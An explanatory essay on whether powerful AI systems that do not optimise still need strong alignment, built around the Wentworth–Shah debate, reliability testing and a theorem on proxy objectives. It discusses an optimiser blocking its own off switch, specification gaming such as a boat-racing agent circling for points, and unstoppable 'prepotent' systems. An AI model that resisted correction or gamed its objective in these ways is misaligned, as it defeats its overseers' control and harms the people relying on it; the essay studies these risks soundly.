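# Do powerful systems that do not optimise need strong alignment when their effects are large and fast?

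## What the question means

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave as people want. Much of the writing on it concerns systems that pursue goals, because a system with the wrong goal may work against the people who try to correct it. A nuclear missile has no goals, but an officer confused by its control panel could launch it by mistake and kill millions of people. Some AI systems may come to pose a similar danger. They would have no goals of their own, but one error in using them could do enormous damage before anyone noticed.

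The question arose in an online exchange between the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, and it has two parts. The first is whether a powerful system that does not optimise, but has large and fast effects, needs strong alignment. Strong alignment means that what the system does matches what people want across everything it can affect, including in situations nobody listed. The second is whether the system's design can reduce that need, for instance through physical barriers, slow operation, a way to undo its effects, or a division of roles. The answer to both can be yes, because a system that needs strong alignment now may need much less of it after a redesign. The answers depend on several words that writers use differently, and "optimisation" causes the most confusion.

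### Optimisation

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines optimisation by behaviour. An optimising system is a physical process that predictably moves some part of the world towards a small set of target configurations, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances. A growing tree is an optimising system because it still grows towards its full size if someone cuts off a branch. A satellite is not, because a push puts it into a new orbit, where it stays.

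*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by what happens inside the system. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. Its designer optimised it by searching among possible ways of closing a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues concede that one can always invent an objective that a thing's behaviour maximises, but it is of no use to know, for example, that a brick perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like that brick.

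Flint agrees that the bottle cap is not an optimiser, but his reason is that water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The two definitions differ on the tree, which grows towards a target without comparing alternatives. They can also differ on a route planner, which is an optimiser by the search definition because it compares thousands of routes. But if the driver ignores the route it prints, nothing outside the computer moves towards a target, so the planner is not an optimiser by Flint's definition.

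Researchers have not agreed on how to define optimisation. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from one AI research group, lists an exact definition among the group's core research problems, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The search definition is more useful for missiles and AI tools because engineers can try to build them without a search, though training may produce one they never intended. Under this definition, an optimiser searches among possible actions or outputs for those that bring about some outcome. A non-optimising system responds to its inputs without such a search.

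Optimisation also comes in degrees. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimising power as a quantity that starts at zero, where each possible outcome keeps its initial probability. As the power rises, probability shifts towards the outcomes with the highest value. The paper uses a "Boltzmann optimiser". The usual Boltzmann form multiplies the initial probability of each outcome *x* by *e*^(*βv*(*x*)), where *v*(*x*) is the outcome's value and *β* is the optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose four outcomes start out equally likely and have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best outcome has a probability of 25% when *β* is 0, about 64% when *β* is 1, and more than 99.99% when *β* is 10.

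A missile scores zero on a scale of optimising power. Such a scale measures how strongly a system favours some outcomes over others, not how large those outcomes are, so a system with no optimising power can still cause a catastrophe.

It also matters where the optimisation happens. It can happen in the process that made a system, as with the designer of the bottle cap, or in machine learning, where an algorithm adjusts a network's parameters until its errors are low. It can happen in the running system, as in the route planner. The output can also be the result of a search. A molecule that a program picked from millions of candidates may have extreme properties, although the molecule itself does not search. A neural network that labels photographs was heavily optimised in training, but it generally does not optimise anything when it runs, and its output is only a label. If the output were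 a blueprint or software, the user might end up with a highly optimised object, or even a new optimiser.

### Tools, agents and strong alignment

A tool AI answers or designs on request and leaves action to its user, while an agent chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. This distinction is different from the one between systems that optimise and systems that do not. The route planner and the photograph labeller are both tools, but only the planner optimises. Calling an AI system "only a tool" therefore tells us who takes the action, but not whether the system optimises. A machine can also act without human approval and still not be an agent. For example, a car's airbag controller fires the airbag when it receives a signal from a sensor, without comparing alternatives.

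"Strong alignment" already has another published meaning. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, use the term only for systems that understand human values and can reason about intentions and represent the effects of actions. Their example of weak alignment is privacy. If a programmer can list the kinds of personal data a system must not disclose, the system can protect them without understanding what privacy means to people. Dignity is hard to protect this way, because people disagree about what it is and cannot list everything that violates it.

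In 2023 and 2024 the three researchers tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on this point. All three recognised threats to dignity when the question mentioned dignity, but they mostly failed in four scenarios that did not name the value at stake. Those models are long out of date, so the results are poor evidence about current ones, but the difference between values that people can list and values that they cannot does not depend on these results.

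Under this definition, a missile could never have strong alignment, because it understands nothing, so it would be pointless to ask whether it needs it. The question makes sense only if strong alignment describes what a system does. Khamassi and colleagues set aside a kind of alignment closer to this meaning, the kind that fails because people gave the system an ill-defined task and left some of their constraints unstated. A system can fail in that way regardless of how much it understands.

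A narrow safety requirement, at the other extreme, is a short, explicit condition that a system must meet, such as "no detonation without the arming signal". Engineers can test a device against it. Khamassi and colleagues observe that an aircraft's autopilot makes its calculations without needing to imagine that there are people on board. This is tolerable because its designers have already turned the passengers' interests into limits on how the aircraft may fly. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can do the same for a system with much wider effects.

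Doing what the operator intends is also different from producing a good result. If a crew drops a bomb on purpose and it explodes over its target, it has done what they intended, but the bombing may still be an atrocity. An arming signal guards only against explosions that nobody ordered. Bad orders are a problem for commanders, courts and politicians.

### Large, fast and irreversible

Effects can be large, fast or irreversible. These properties often occur together, but they are distinct. An effect is large if it reaches many people or much of what they depend on. It is fast if no person has time to check it before it is complete. It is irreversible if nobody can restore what it destroyed. A national blackout is large and fast, but engineers can usually restore power. The extinction of a species may take decades, but it is irreversible. An airbag is very fast, but its effects stay inside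 one car.

Whether an effect is "fast" in this sense depends on whether people can notice it and intervene in time, not on a fixed number of seconds. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months was enough time to discover the problem by inspecting the warehouse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes the example at length. Wiener, a mathematician, also considered machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", and concluded that people who use them had better be sure that the machine has the purpose they really desire. Because this warning is about cases where people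 cannot intervene, it leaves room for the reply that people who can intervene need not be as sure.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists factors that developers must consider when they look for systemic risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Three of these factors apply whether or not the model has a goal: whether a risk can spread at scale, whether it can materialise fast enough to outpace mitigations, and whether the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.

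### Unstoppable effects without an agent

Critch and Krueger use the term "prepotent" for the extreme case. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. Merely altering the character of the change does not count as stopping it.

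This definition does not require agency. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, including tools. They also choose not to start from superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, because the standard arguments that it would be unstoppable seem to depend on it being something like a rational agent. They consider that assumption unnecessary.

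They name three capabilities that might make a system prepotent: replicating itself rapidly, outperforming the world's scientists and engineers at independent research, and manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources. Rapid self-replication is the clearest case without agency. A virus that gets past the immune system can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself as a side effect of copying itself. The other two are harder to picture in a system with no goals, although a person with goals might direct a tool that had these capabilities.

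Whether the virus counts as an optimising system depends on the definition. It runs no search, so it does not optimise under the search definition. Under the behavioural definition, an infection looks much like an optimising system, since it can take hold from many starting points and recover after a treatment that kills only part of it. People might therefore be unable to stop something either because it re-establishes itself after each attempt, as an infection may, or because it is over before anybody can act, as a nuclear explosion is. A delay before firing would help against the accidental explosion, but delaying a process that recovers from interference may only postpone the harm.

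Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. A system passes this test if it leaves people alive, which is far less than strong alignment demands. Critch and Krueger still expect that an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would most likely be deadly, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. Human survival depends on conditions such as oxygen, liquid water, tolerable temperatures and digestible food, and a transformation of the whole planet could violate any one of them. These conditions make a short list that seems suited to a narrow safety requirement, but an engineer who has the list still does not know which of a system's actions would violate one of them years later.

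### The questions to put to each case

Prepotence is a very demanding standard. A single missile falls well short of it and can still kill millions. To compare systems that range from bombs to AI design tools, one needs questions that apply whether or not the system has a goal:

1. How large could the effect of one failure be?
2. How fast does the effect arrive, compared with the time a person needs to notice it, understand it and step in?
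3. Can anyone undo it, and how much would remain lost?
4. Did the designers know beforehand how the system could fail? It is hard to build a barrier against a failure that nobody has imagined.
5. Could people survive the first failure and learn from it? Engineers in many fields have improved their designs by studying accidents, which is possible only if someone is left to study them.
6. Who had to specify what people wanted, and how completely? The engineer who designs a weapon's safety catch may need one sentence about an arming signal. Someone who asks a tool AI to design a drug has to convey, or rely on the system to supply, everything that the drug must not do.

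## The argument between Wentworth and Shah

Wentworth starts with the last of these questions, about who had to specify what people wanted. In *Alignment as Translation* (Wentworth, 2020), he argues that the central problem of alignment is to turn what people mean into instructions that a machine carries out as meant. Shah, who was then writing the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field, replied in the comments. They disagreed at first about optimisation, and later about rare errors and whether anyone can find them in time.

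### The translation problem

Computing power and information keep getting cheaper, and Wentworth asks what would happen if they became almost free. Software could then model the physical world almost perfectly, down to the molecules, and predict whatever anyone asked about it. People would still have to tell it what they wanted. They want things like healthy cats, but a model of molecules does not label anything as a cat. It could predict the vibrations in the air when somebody says "cat" and the movement of every cell in the animal without connecting the two, so somebody would have to supply that connection.

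Wentworth compares this to translating English into Korean. Programmers translate by hand when they break a wish down into steps that a computer can execute, which is slow and prone to error. Teaching by example can go wrong, though it seems easier. If you point at trees and say "tree" to Korean speakers who do not know that they are in a language lesson, they may learn something else. Paying them for correct translations works only if you can check the translations. Wentworth expects the machine to learn to translate for itself eventually, but he calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because someone must first get across the instruction "please learn this language" without the machine's help.

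One commenter doubted that an advanced AI would think in molecules, since it would more likely form concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that real systems often will, but replied that this makes translation easier only to the extent that their concepts resemble ours. Large language models, which learn from human writing, have since made a close resemblance look more likely than it did in 2020. They usually interpret instructions in ordinary English correctly. Rare misreadings remain possible, and the rest of the argument is largely about those. Another commenter pointed out that even if an AI understood us as well as another person does, the problems of interpretation that lawyers deal with would remain.

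### Danger without optimisation

Shah noticed that this account does not require the AI to optimise for anything. He said that if mistranslation were the whole problem, he would probably not argue that AI is a serious risk, because we would turn the AI off when it started doing something other than what we asked for.

Wentworth answered that AI is dangerous for one reason, extreme capabilities, and hard to align for another, translation. He wrote that anything with extreme capabilities needs alignment, even outside AI, since nobody wants a confusing interface on a nuclear silo. A great deal of optimising power is sufficient for extreme capabilities but not necessary. He asked Shah to imagine an AI that, like a nuclear weapon, is dangerous because it can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it. It might be able to set off all the world's nuclear weapons at once,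 or design and print a deadly virus. If it were as opaque as the AI of 2020, and surprised its users as often, he expected things to end badly.

The example of setting off existing weapons supports his claim better than the example of designing a new virus. Setting off weapons requires access to the controls but no search. Designing a virus would normally involve searching through many candidates, so a system that did it might well be an optimiser, even if it had no goals in the world beyond its answer.

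Smaller accidents might warn us first, but Wentworth listed several ways in which the warning could fail. People may ignore the risks of a system that is usually very useful, or patch each error without fixing its cause. A translation may be more likely to go catastrophically wrong than slightly wrong, which would leave few small accidents to learn from. Errors may also be too rare to appear in tests, or may not look like errors to whoever checks the details. His last point was that an optimiser searches for whatever scores well, so it tends to run into the gaps in its instructions, and its designers may see this happen early. A system that does not optimise does not search in this way, so the gaps can stay hidden until an unusual input reaches one.

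### Undo buttons and slow operation

Shah accepted that a tool AI capable of large, fast and irreversible changes would be dangerous, but he disagreed with Wentworth about the remedy. He would look for ways to ensure the system has an undo button and acts slowly, much as he assumed that nuclear power plants have redundant ways to shut down. Someone would still have to translate "undo" and "slowly" into terms the machine can use, but he thought this would be easier than translating everything people care about.

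In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that an undo button or off switch would be his preferred approach if bad translation were the main source of risk, but that optimisation rules it out. An optimiser might prevent people from pressing the button, because pressing it would interfere with what the optimiser was trying to bring about. On his view, non-optimising systems therefore have a real advantage, since they do not resist correction.

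Wentworth first replied that, in many applications, waiting for a person to check what the system is doing removes most of the reason for using it. He had seen this problem at a mortgage start-up that tried to automate loan approvals. About 90% of the conditions that borrowers had to meet were fairly easy to automate, but most loans had something odd about them, such as alimony income or a roof under repair, and so still needed a person. If, hypothetically, each loan had 20 conditions and each condition had an independent 90% chance of being routine, only about 12% of loans (0.9^20) would go through without human help.

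He also objected that "reversible" is one of the human concepts that need translating. Suppose a water company tells a system to take only reversible actions, and the system drains a lake that it can refill. Refilling the lake restores the water level but doesn't bring back the fish that died. The company has to say which features of the lake matter, and that list may be long.

An undo button is also useless if nobody realises they should press it. People may watch a harmful change happen slowly and fail to stop it because they do not understand it in enough detail. For instance, a company might check an AI-designed food preservative for months and approve it, though it damages the kidneys after ten years of use. Wentworth thought slow operation would make the AI somewhat less dangerous but would do little for translation. If a system still misunderstands after millions or billions of rounds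 of feedback in training, a few more rounds after deployment are unlikely to correct the misunderstanding. He allowed that these last rounds might be of higher quality.

Shah agreed with nearly all of this. He estimated that slow and reversible operation would remove about 95% of the problems, and argued that if it was easier than full alignment, it was probably the best thing to work on next. He thought the drawbacks of working this way would shrink as users gained experience. They would start with simple tasks that they could check quickly, let the system do those tasks faster once they had worked out the bugs, and then move on to harder ones.

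The 95% is a share of problems, not of harm, and neither man had data for it. If 95 faults out of 100 each waste an afternoon and the other five each kill a thousand people, a safeguard that catches only the 95 prevents almost none of the harm. Shah's safeguards could do better, because a pause or an undo button works on any error that people notice in time, common or rare. They fail on errors that nobody recognises, which could include some of the worst.

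### The remaining 5%

Wentworth agreed that the figure might be right but still thought the conclusion was wrong. He expected most of the value, and most of the risk, to lie in the long tail of rare situations, which together matter but seldom appear in testing. If the remaining 5% of problems are deadly, likely to occur eventually and too rare to catch in tests, removing the other 95% hardly reduces the risk. For example, if a fault causes a disaster once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people use the system ten million times a year, they should expect ten disasters in the first year.

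Shah replied that the 95% solution is only the first step, because the resulting system can help design a better one that removes 99% of the risk, and so on until almost none is left. Wentworth doubted that a system offering perhaps a tenth of the possible value would help much. He thought it more likely that the first system would get its users from 95% to 96%, and that the next would get them to 96.5%.

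These guesses lead to very different outcomes. In Shah's version, the remaining problems fall from 5% to 1%. If each later system also removes four fifths of what is left, they fall to 0.2% and then 0.04%. In Wentworth's version, they fall from 5% to 4% and then 3.5%. If each improvement is still half the size of the one before, the improvements add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2 percentage points, so the remainder never falls below 3%.

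Suppose that each generation of systems would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe without safeguards, and that this chance shrinks in proportion to the remaining problems. On Shah's path, the chances for successive generations are 0.5%, 0.1%, 0.02% and so on, for a total of about 0.6% however long the process lasts. On Wentworth's path, every generation carries a chance of at least 0.3%, and the total exceeds one in four after a hundred generations. The total risk therefore depends mostly on whether each system makes the next one much better, and a first safeguard that removes 95% of the problems is compatible with either path. Shah said that his optimism on this point was an intuition for which he had no good arguments. Wentworth claimed only that his version was more likely than not.

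Wentworth also questioned whether the first system could improve the translation. If your English–Korean dictionary is 95% accurate, you can use it to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help, but your request may contain the error. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" are nearly the same sentence, and an AI might give the same answer to both for a long time before the difference mattered. Clever processing can't make data that is accurate to within 5% more accurate without new information about what people meant. Shah's answer was to try things, see whether the AI did what was wanted, and unplug it if everything went wrong. Trials provide new information, but mostly about common cases, and unplugging works only if someone can still do it after the mistake.

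### Fires, cars and partial concessions

Wentworth returned to the subject later that spring in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020). He imagined a fire insurer whose monthly claims come to about *N* million dollars with a probability proportional to 1/*N*^1.5. Claims of that size add an amount proportional to *N* × 1/*N*^1.5, or 1/√*N*, to the expected monthly bill. The sum of 1/√*N* over all *N* grows without limit, so the expected loss is infinite, although every actual loss is finite. If the company studies each fire and prevents others like it, it soon gets rid of the common ones, but the expected loss is still infinite, and the company no longer has the moderately bad fires that might have warned it.

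Commenters objected that no insurer can lose more than the total value of its policies, and with any such cap the expected loss is finite. Wentworth accepted that most losses are capped in this way, but made an exception for risks to human survival, where a single event can matter more than all the others together. His main argument for ordinary machines was that they can fail in too many different ways. He gave the example of a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, and counted 100^6, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. Counting each set of six only once reduces that to about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

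One commenter pointed out that a large number of possible failures does not make any of them likely, and that self-driving cars at the time tended to fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. Wentworth replied that engineers still fixing such errors had not yet reached the long tail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, also holds that unusual situations decide whether autonomous vehicles are safe, but his remedy is closer to Shah's. He is hopeful about remote assistance, where a person helps the car from a distance, if companies take its effectiveness seriously. Such help can spare engineers from solving every rare case in advance, as long as the car recognises that it needs help and can wait for it.

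The follow-up somewhat persuaded Shah that he had been wrong to say that testing and reversibility would be enough if alignment were only about translation. But he doubted the insurance model and proposed one with a threshold, in which a product might capture 1% of its market when it fails once in a thousand uses, 50% at once in ten thousand and 99% at once in a hundred thousand. He argued that reaching the threshold takes more work than people expect, but that in some fields testing can be enough to reach it, and that the large technology companies earn enormous sums from software that they release with bugs and then repair. Wentworth agreed about the bugs, but answered that lawsuits would have put those companies out of business if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody.

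Shah then distinguished AI mistakes from attempts to cause catastrophe, which matters for systems without goals. He thought it quite likely that AI systems would make stupid mistakes, possibly bad enough to kill people. But he considered it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake, so he thought only systems "trying" to cause one needed attention. He argued that any system able to cause one would have to cope well with situations it had never met, and would then presumably cope with rare cases too. Wentworth replied that a system can be good at predicting new situations and still bad at doing what people want in them, which Shah had already conceded was plausible. The two ended in broad agreement, with Wentworth putting the chance that advanced AI turns out aligned by default at 20% or more.

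Shah's point is persuasive for a system that would have to invent its own means of destruction, but much weaker for one that people have connected to existing means. A faulty launch computer, for example, could start a nuclear war without having to cope with new situations.

### What testing can show

Shah's programme depends on knowing when a system has earned more speed or less supervision. How many successful trials would justify that? Suppose that each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still credible after *n* successes, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

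(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure put the bound at 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials, and if one of those fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

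The trials also have to resemble real use. Engineers learn little about how an AI will answer a hard question by testing it on three million easy ones. If a real failure would be catastrophic, they must run the trials in a simulation or with the dangerous parts disconnected, and they can only hope that this doesn't change the result.

Some engineers need failure rates far below one in a million. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so the average wait for a first failure when testing a single copy is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait is still 114 years.

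Butler and Finelli then asked whether it would help to fix each fault and predict the improvement, as Shah's approach would do. In an earlier experiment with six programs, removing the first few bugs from one program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They assumed that this rapid improvement would continue. Even then, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

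One of Butler and Finelli's calculations favours slow systems. A system that receives only one input a month has few chances to fail, so if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They warn that this seldom helps in practice, because slow systems usually take longer over each input and someone has to check whether each answer is right. An AI whose answers take an expert a week to check would be very hard to test that quickly.

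Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures shows that it has not.

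This pattern resembles Wentworth's sequence more than Shah's, although it comes from conventional software that people repaired without help from an improving AI. The two papers also describe limits only on what engineers can demonstrate. A program may be extremely reliable even if nobody can prove it, but that possibility gives little reassurance to someone deciding whether to connect it to a weapon.

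Using separate barriers can reduce the number of trials needed. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand trials, and they fail independently, both will fail together about once in a million. By the rule of three, 3,000 successful trials of each barrier would support this, 6,000 in all instead of three million. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish it for separately written programs at the reliability levels they consider, because this too would take an impractical amount of testing. The assumption may also be false, since different programmers can make the same mistake.

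Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining evidence, including tests, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice, raises the level of reliability one can demonstrate, but not by enough. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their work. The problem remained. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although it acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

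### A badly aimed death ray

A thought experiment from the debate about superintelligence presents an extreme case of Wentworth's worry. A rich eccentric orders an engineer to destroy Jupiter with a beam weapon fired from a cavern, through a tunnel to the surface. The weapon runs on crystals that emit a beam when poked, and a harder poke produces a stronger beam. The beam's direction also changes with the force of the poke, in ways the engineer cannot fully predict. If the beam touches the tunnel wall, it destroys the Earth.

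The engineer tries one safeguard after another. Thicker shielding fails because the beam goes straight through it. An off switch fails because the beam kills everyone before anyone can perceive the misfire. An automatic system for correcting the aim is faster, but a fraction of a second in the wrong direction is enough to kill everyone. Experiments at low power let the engineer predict the beam's direction at the next setting with 97% confidence, but the remaining error is fatal. Using several beams to cancel out each other's errors fails because the errors do not cancel exactly. A weak beam is safe but cannot move Jupiter.

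The author admits that the story does not prove that AI is like this. It shows the conditions under which every safeguard of this kind would fail. The smallest error must be fatal, and it must be impossible to check the aim before firing, contain the effect with a barrier, or cut it off in time. The employer must also insist on both the cavern and full power. The engineer could avoid the tunnel by firing from space, but the employer has ruled that out.

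Real devices meet some of these conditions and miss others. Once a nuclear bomb begins to explode, no shield or switch will help the people beside it. But the bomb does not explode until energy reaches its detonators, and engineers can build in barriers to block that energy. A reactor can have a mechanism that shuts it down without an operator. The software that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 ran for about 45 minutes before anyone fixed the problem. Unlike the death ray, each of these machines can be stopped before the damage is complete.

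The employer's orders may be the most realistic part of the story. Wentworth's first argument against slow and reversible AI was that competitors would not accept its drawbacks. A company that refuses to slow a system down, or to keep it away from dangerous equipment, has chosen to put its engineers in the situation the story describes. Strong alignment may then be the only protection left, even though a safer design exists.

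### When existing safeguards work

Another commenter under *Alignment as Translation* proposed keeping fast systems separate from unpredictable ones. The commenter pointed out that people already live with machines that do surprising things very quickly, such as high-frequency trading systems, which can shut down automatically when the market moves too much.

Wentworth replied that such safeguards work only if people know in advance what kind of problem can occur, or if the problem does not kill everyone the first time. Traders know that violent market movements are dangerous because somebody understood the systems well enough to expect trouble, or because such a movement happened once and others learned from it. An advanced AI may be too opaque for people to foresee its failures and too powerful for them to survive the first.

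Whether the second condition holds depends on who has to survive. Knight Capital's mistake ended its independence, but other trading firms could still read about it and check their own software. If an accident killed a whole city, the rest of the world could learn from it too, but nobody would agree in advance to lose a city for that lesson.

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because designers need to foresee the harmful effect and a sign that it is coming, but not every cause. A trading halt, for example, responds to a large price movement whatever caused it. This helps most when a machine, such as a bomb, can do only a few kinds of serious harm. The designers of a general-purpose AI would have to list every kind of serious harm that its answers could cause and find a warning sign for each, which brings back much of the translation problem.

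## What optimisation adds to an error

Wentworth expected an optimiser to run into the gaps where the score is high but the result is not what anyone wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned more points by going round in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost than by finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. Others that had to swim or walk got free energy from errors in the simulator's physics.

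Given the same flaw in its instruction, a system that searches for high scores can be far more likely to produce a disaster than one that does not. Suppose that one in a million possible outputs scores extremely well but would be disastrous. A system that ignores the score will produce a disastrous output about once in a million uses. If an optimiser compares three million candidates drawn at random, the chance that at least one is disastrous is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. If one is, the optimiser will choose it because it scores best.

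*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Roughly, each form appears at a higher level of optimisation than the one before. The mildest needs very little, because the highest-scoring option probably owes some of its score to luck. The most severe involves an adversary that manipulates the measure, and the system's own search may produce that adversary once it is powerful enough. Designers may therefore see an optimiser's mild errors early, as Wentworth suggested, but tests on a weak optimiser may not reveal the errors that only a strong one would find.

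### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state this worry as a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward function, *r\**, gives every possible outcome *o* a value between −1 and 1. It is too complex to write down, so the agent works with a proxy, *r̂*, which might count the tests that a program passes or be fitted to people's choices between pairs of examples. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions are "consequentialist", which means that they depend on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them.

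Marklund and colleagues measure how much information the proxy carries about the true reward function by the mutual information *I*(*r\**; *r̂*). This is roughly the number of bits someone learns about what the designer wants by seeing the proxy. The designer has to send the agent a message at least that many bits long.

They define catastrophe by comparing two cases. In the first, the agent follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The best expected true reward from such a policy is the "contemporary value", *V*₀. In the second, a very capable agent understands its environment but maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot might then rearrange the world to suit a random formula applied to its camera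 images. The best expected true reward in this case is the "primordial value", *V̄*, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward around it.

Marklund and colleagues expect *V̄* and *σ̄* to be close to zero and *V*₀ to be well above them. This resembles Critch and Krueger's view that an arbitrarily generated planet would be deadly. They place a safety threshold, *V*†, between *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 and *V*₀, and call any expected true reward below it catastrophic. Such a catastrophe leaves the designer worse off than an agent that does nothing useful would, though it need not kill everyone.

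Their first theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

*I*(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ [1 / sup *p*ₐₜₜ(*o*)] × *d*_KL(Bern(*V*†) ‖ Bern(*V̄* + *σ̄*/2))

The attainability of an outcome, *p*ₐₜₜ(*o*), is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. "sup" means the highest attainability of any outcome. Bern(*p*) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and *d*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two coins that land heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, it is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) bits.

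For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 of 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, dividing by it gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. There are a million rooms full of possible outcomes, and 1% of the outcomes in each are safe. The agent will find only one room open. Raising its chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes about 2.33 bits of advice about that room, but the designer doesn't know which room it will be and so has to write that much advice for all million. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which must list enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach one of them.

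The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel in plain text, although every bit would have to be new information about the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more. Their example is a coding agent, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that one such outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the second factor in the theorem, the divergence, is only the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than a full description takes. It also grows slowly as the baseline falls. A drop from 0.01 to one in a trillion would raise it only from 2.3 bits to about 19. The attainability matters much more. Nobody has measured it for a real system, but at one in a trillion the original 2.3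 million bits would become 2.3 trillion, or about 290 gigabytes.

### Independence, generalisation and limited capability

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about any other's. An agent that knew a flood in one town was bad would have no idea whether a flood in the next town was bad too. People's preferences are not independent in this way, and today's large language models generalise from examples.

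Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for an extreme kind of generalisation. They sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, and the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound has the same form, but attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. That chance tends to be higher, so the bound tends to be lower.

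Marklund and colleagues argue that it need not be much lower. If the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, an agent that cannot reach one of them cannot reach the others either, so the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. If the designer could define a large group that the agent can nearly always reach, such as "the agent has switched itself off and changed nothing else", the first factor would fall to about one and the bound to a few bits. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

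In the model, the designer must also fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The theorem does not cover designers who keep correcting the proxy as they watch the agent work, and Marklund and colleagues consider such correction a promising way to reduce the risk. They also note that companies usually stop training an AI model before releasing it, and that such a model does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective in use. It is an open question whether the AI model behaves as if it did.

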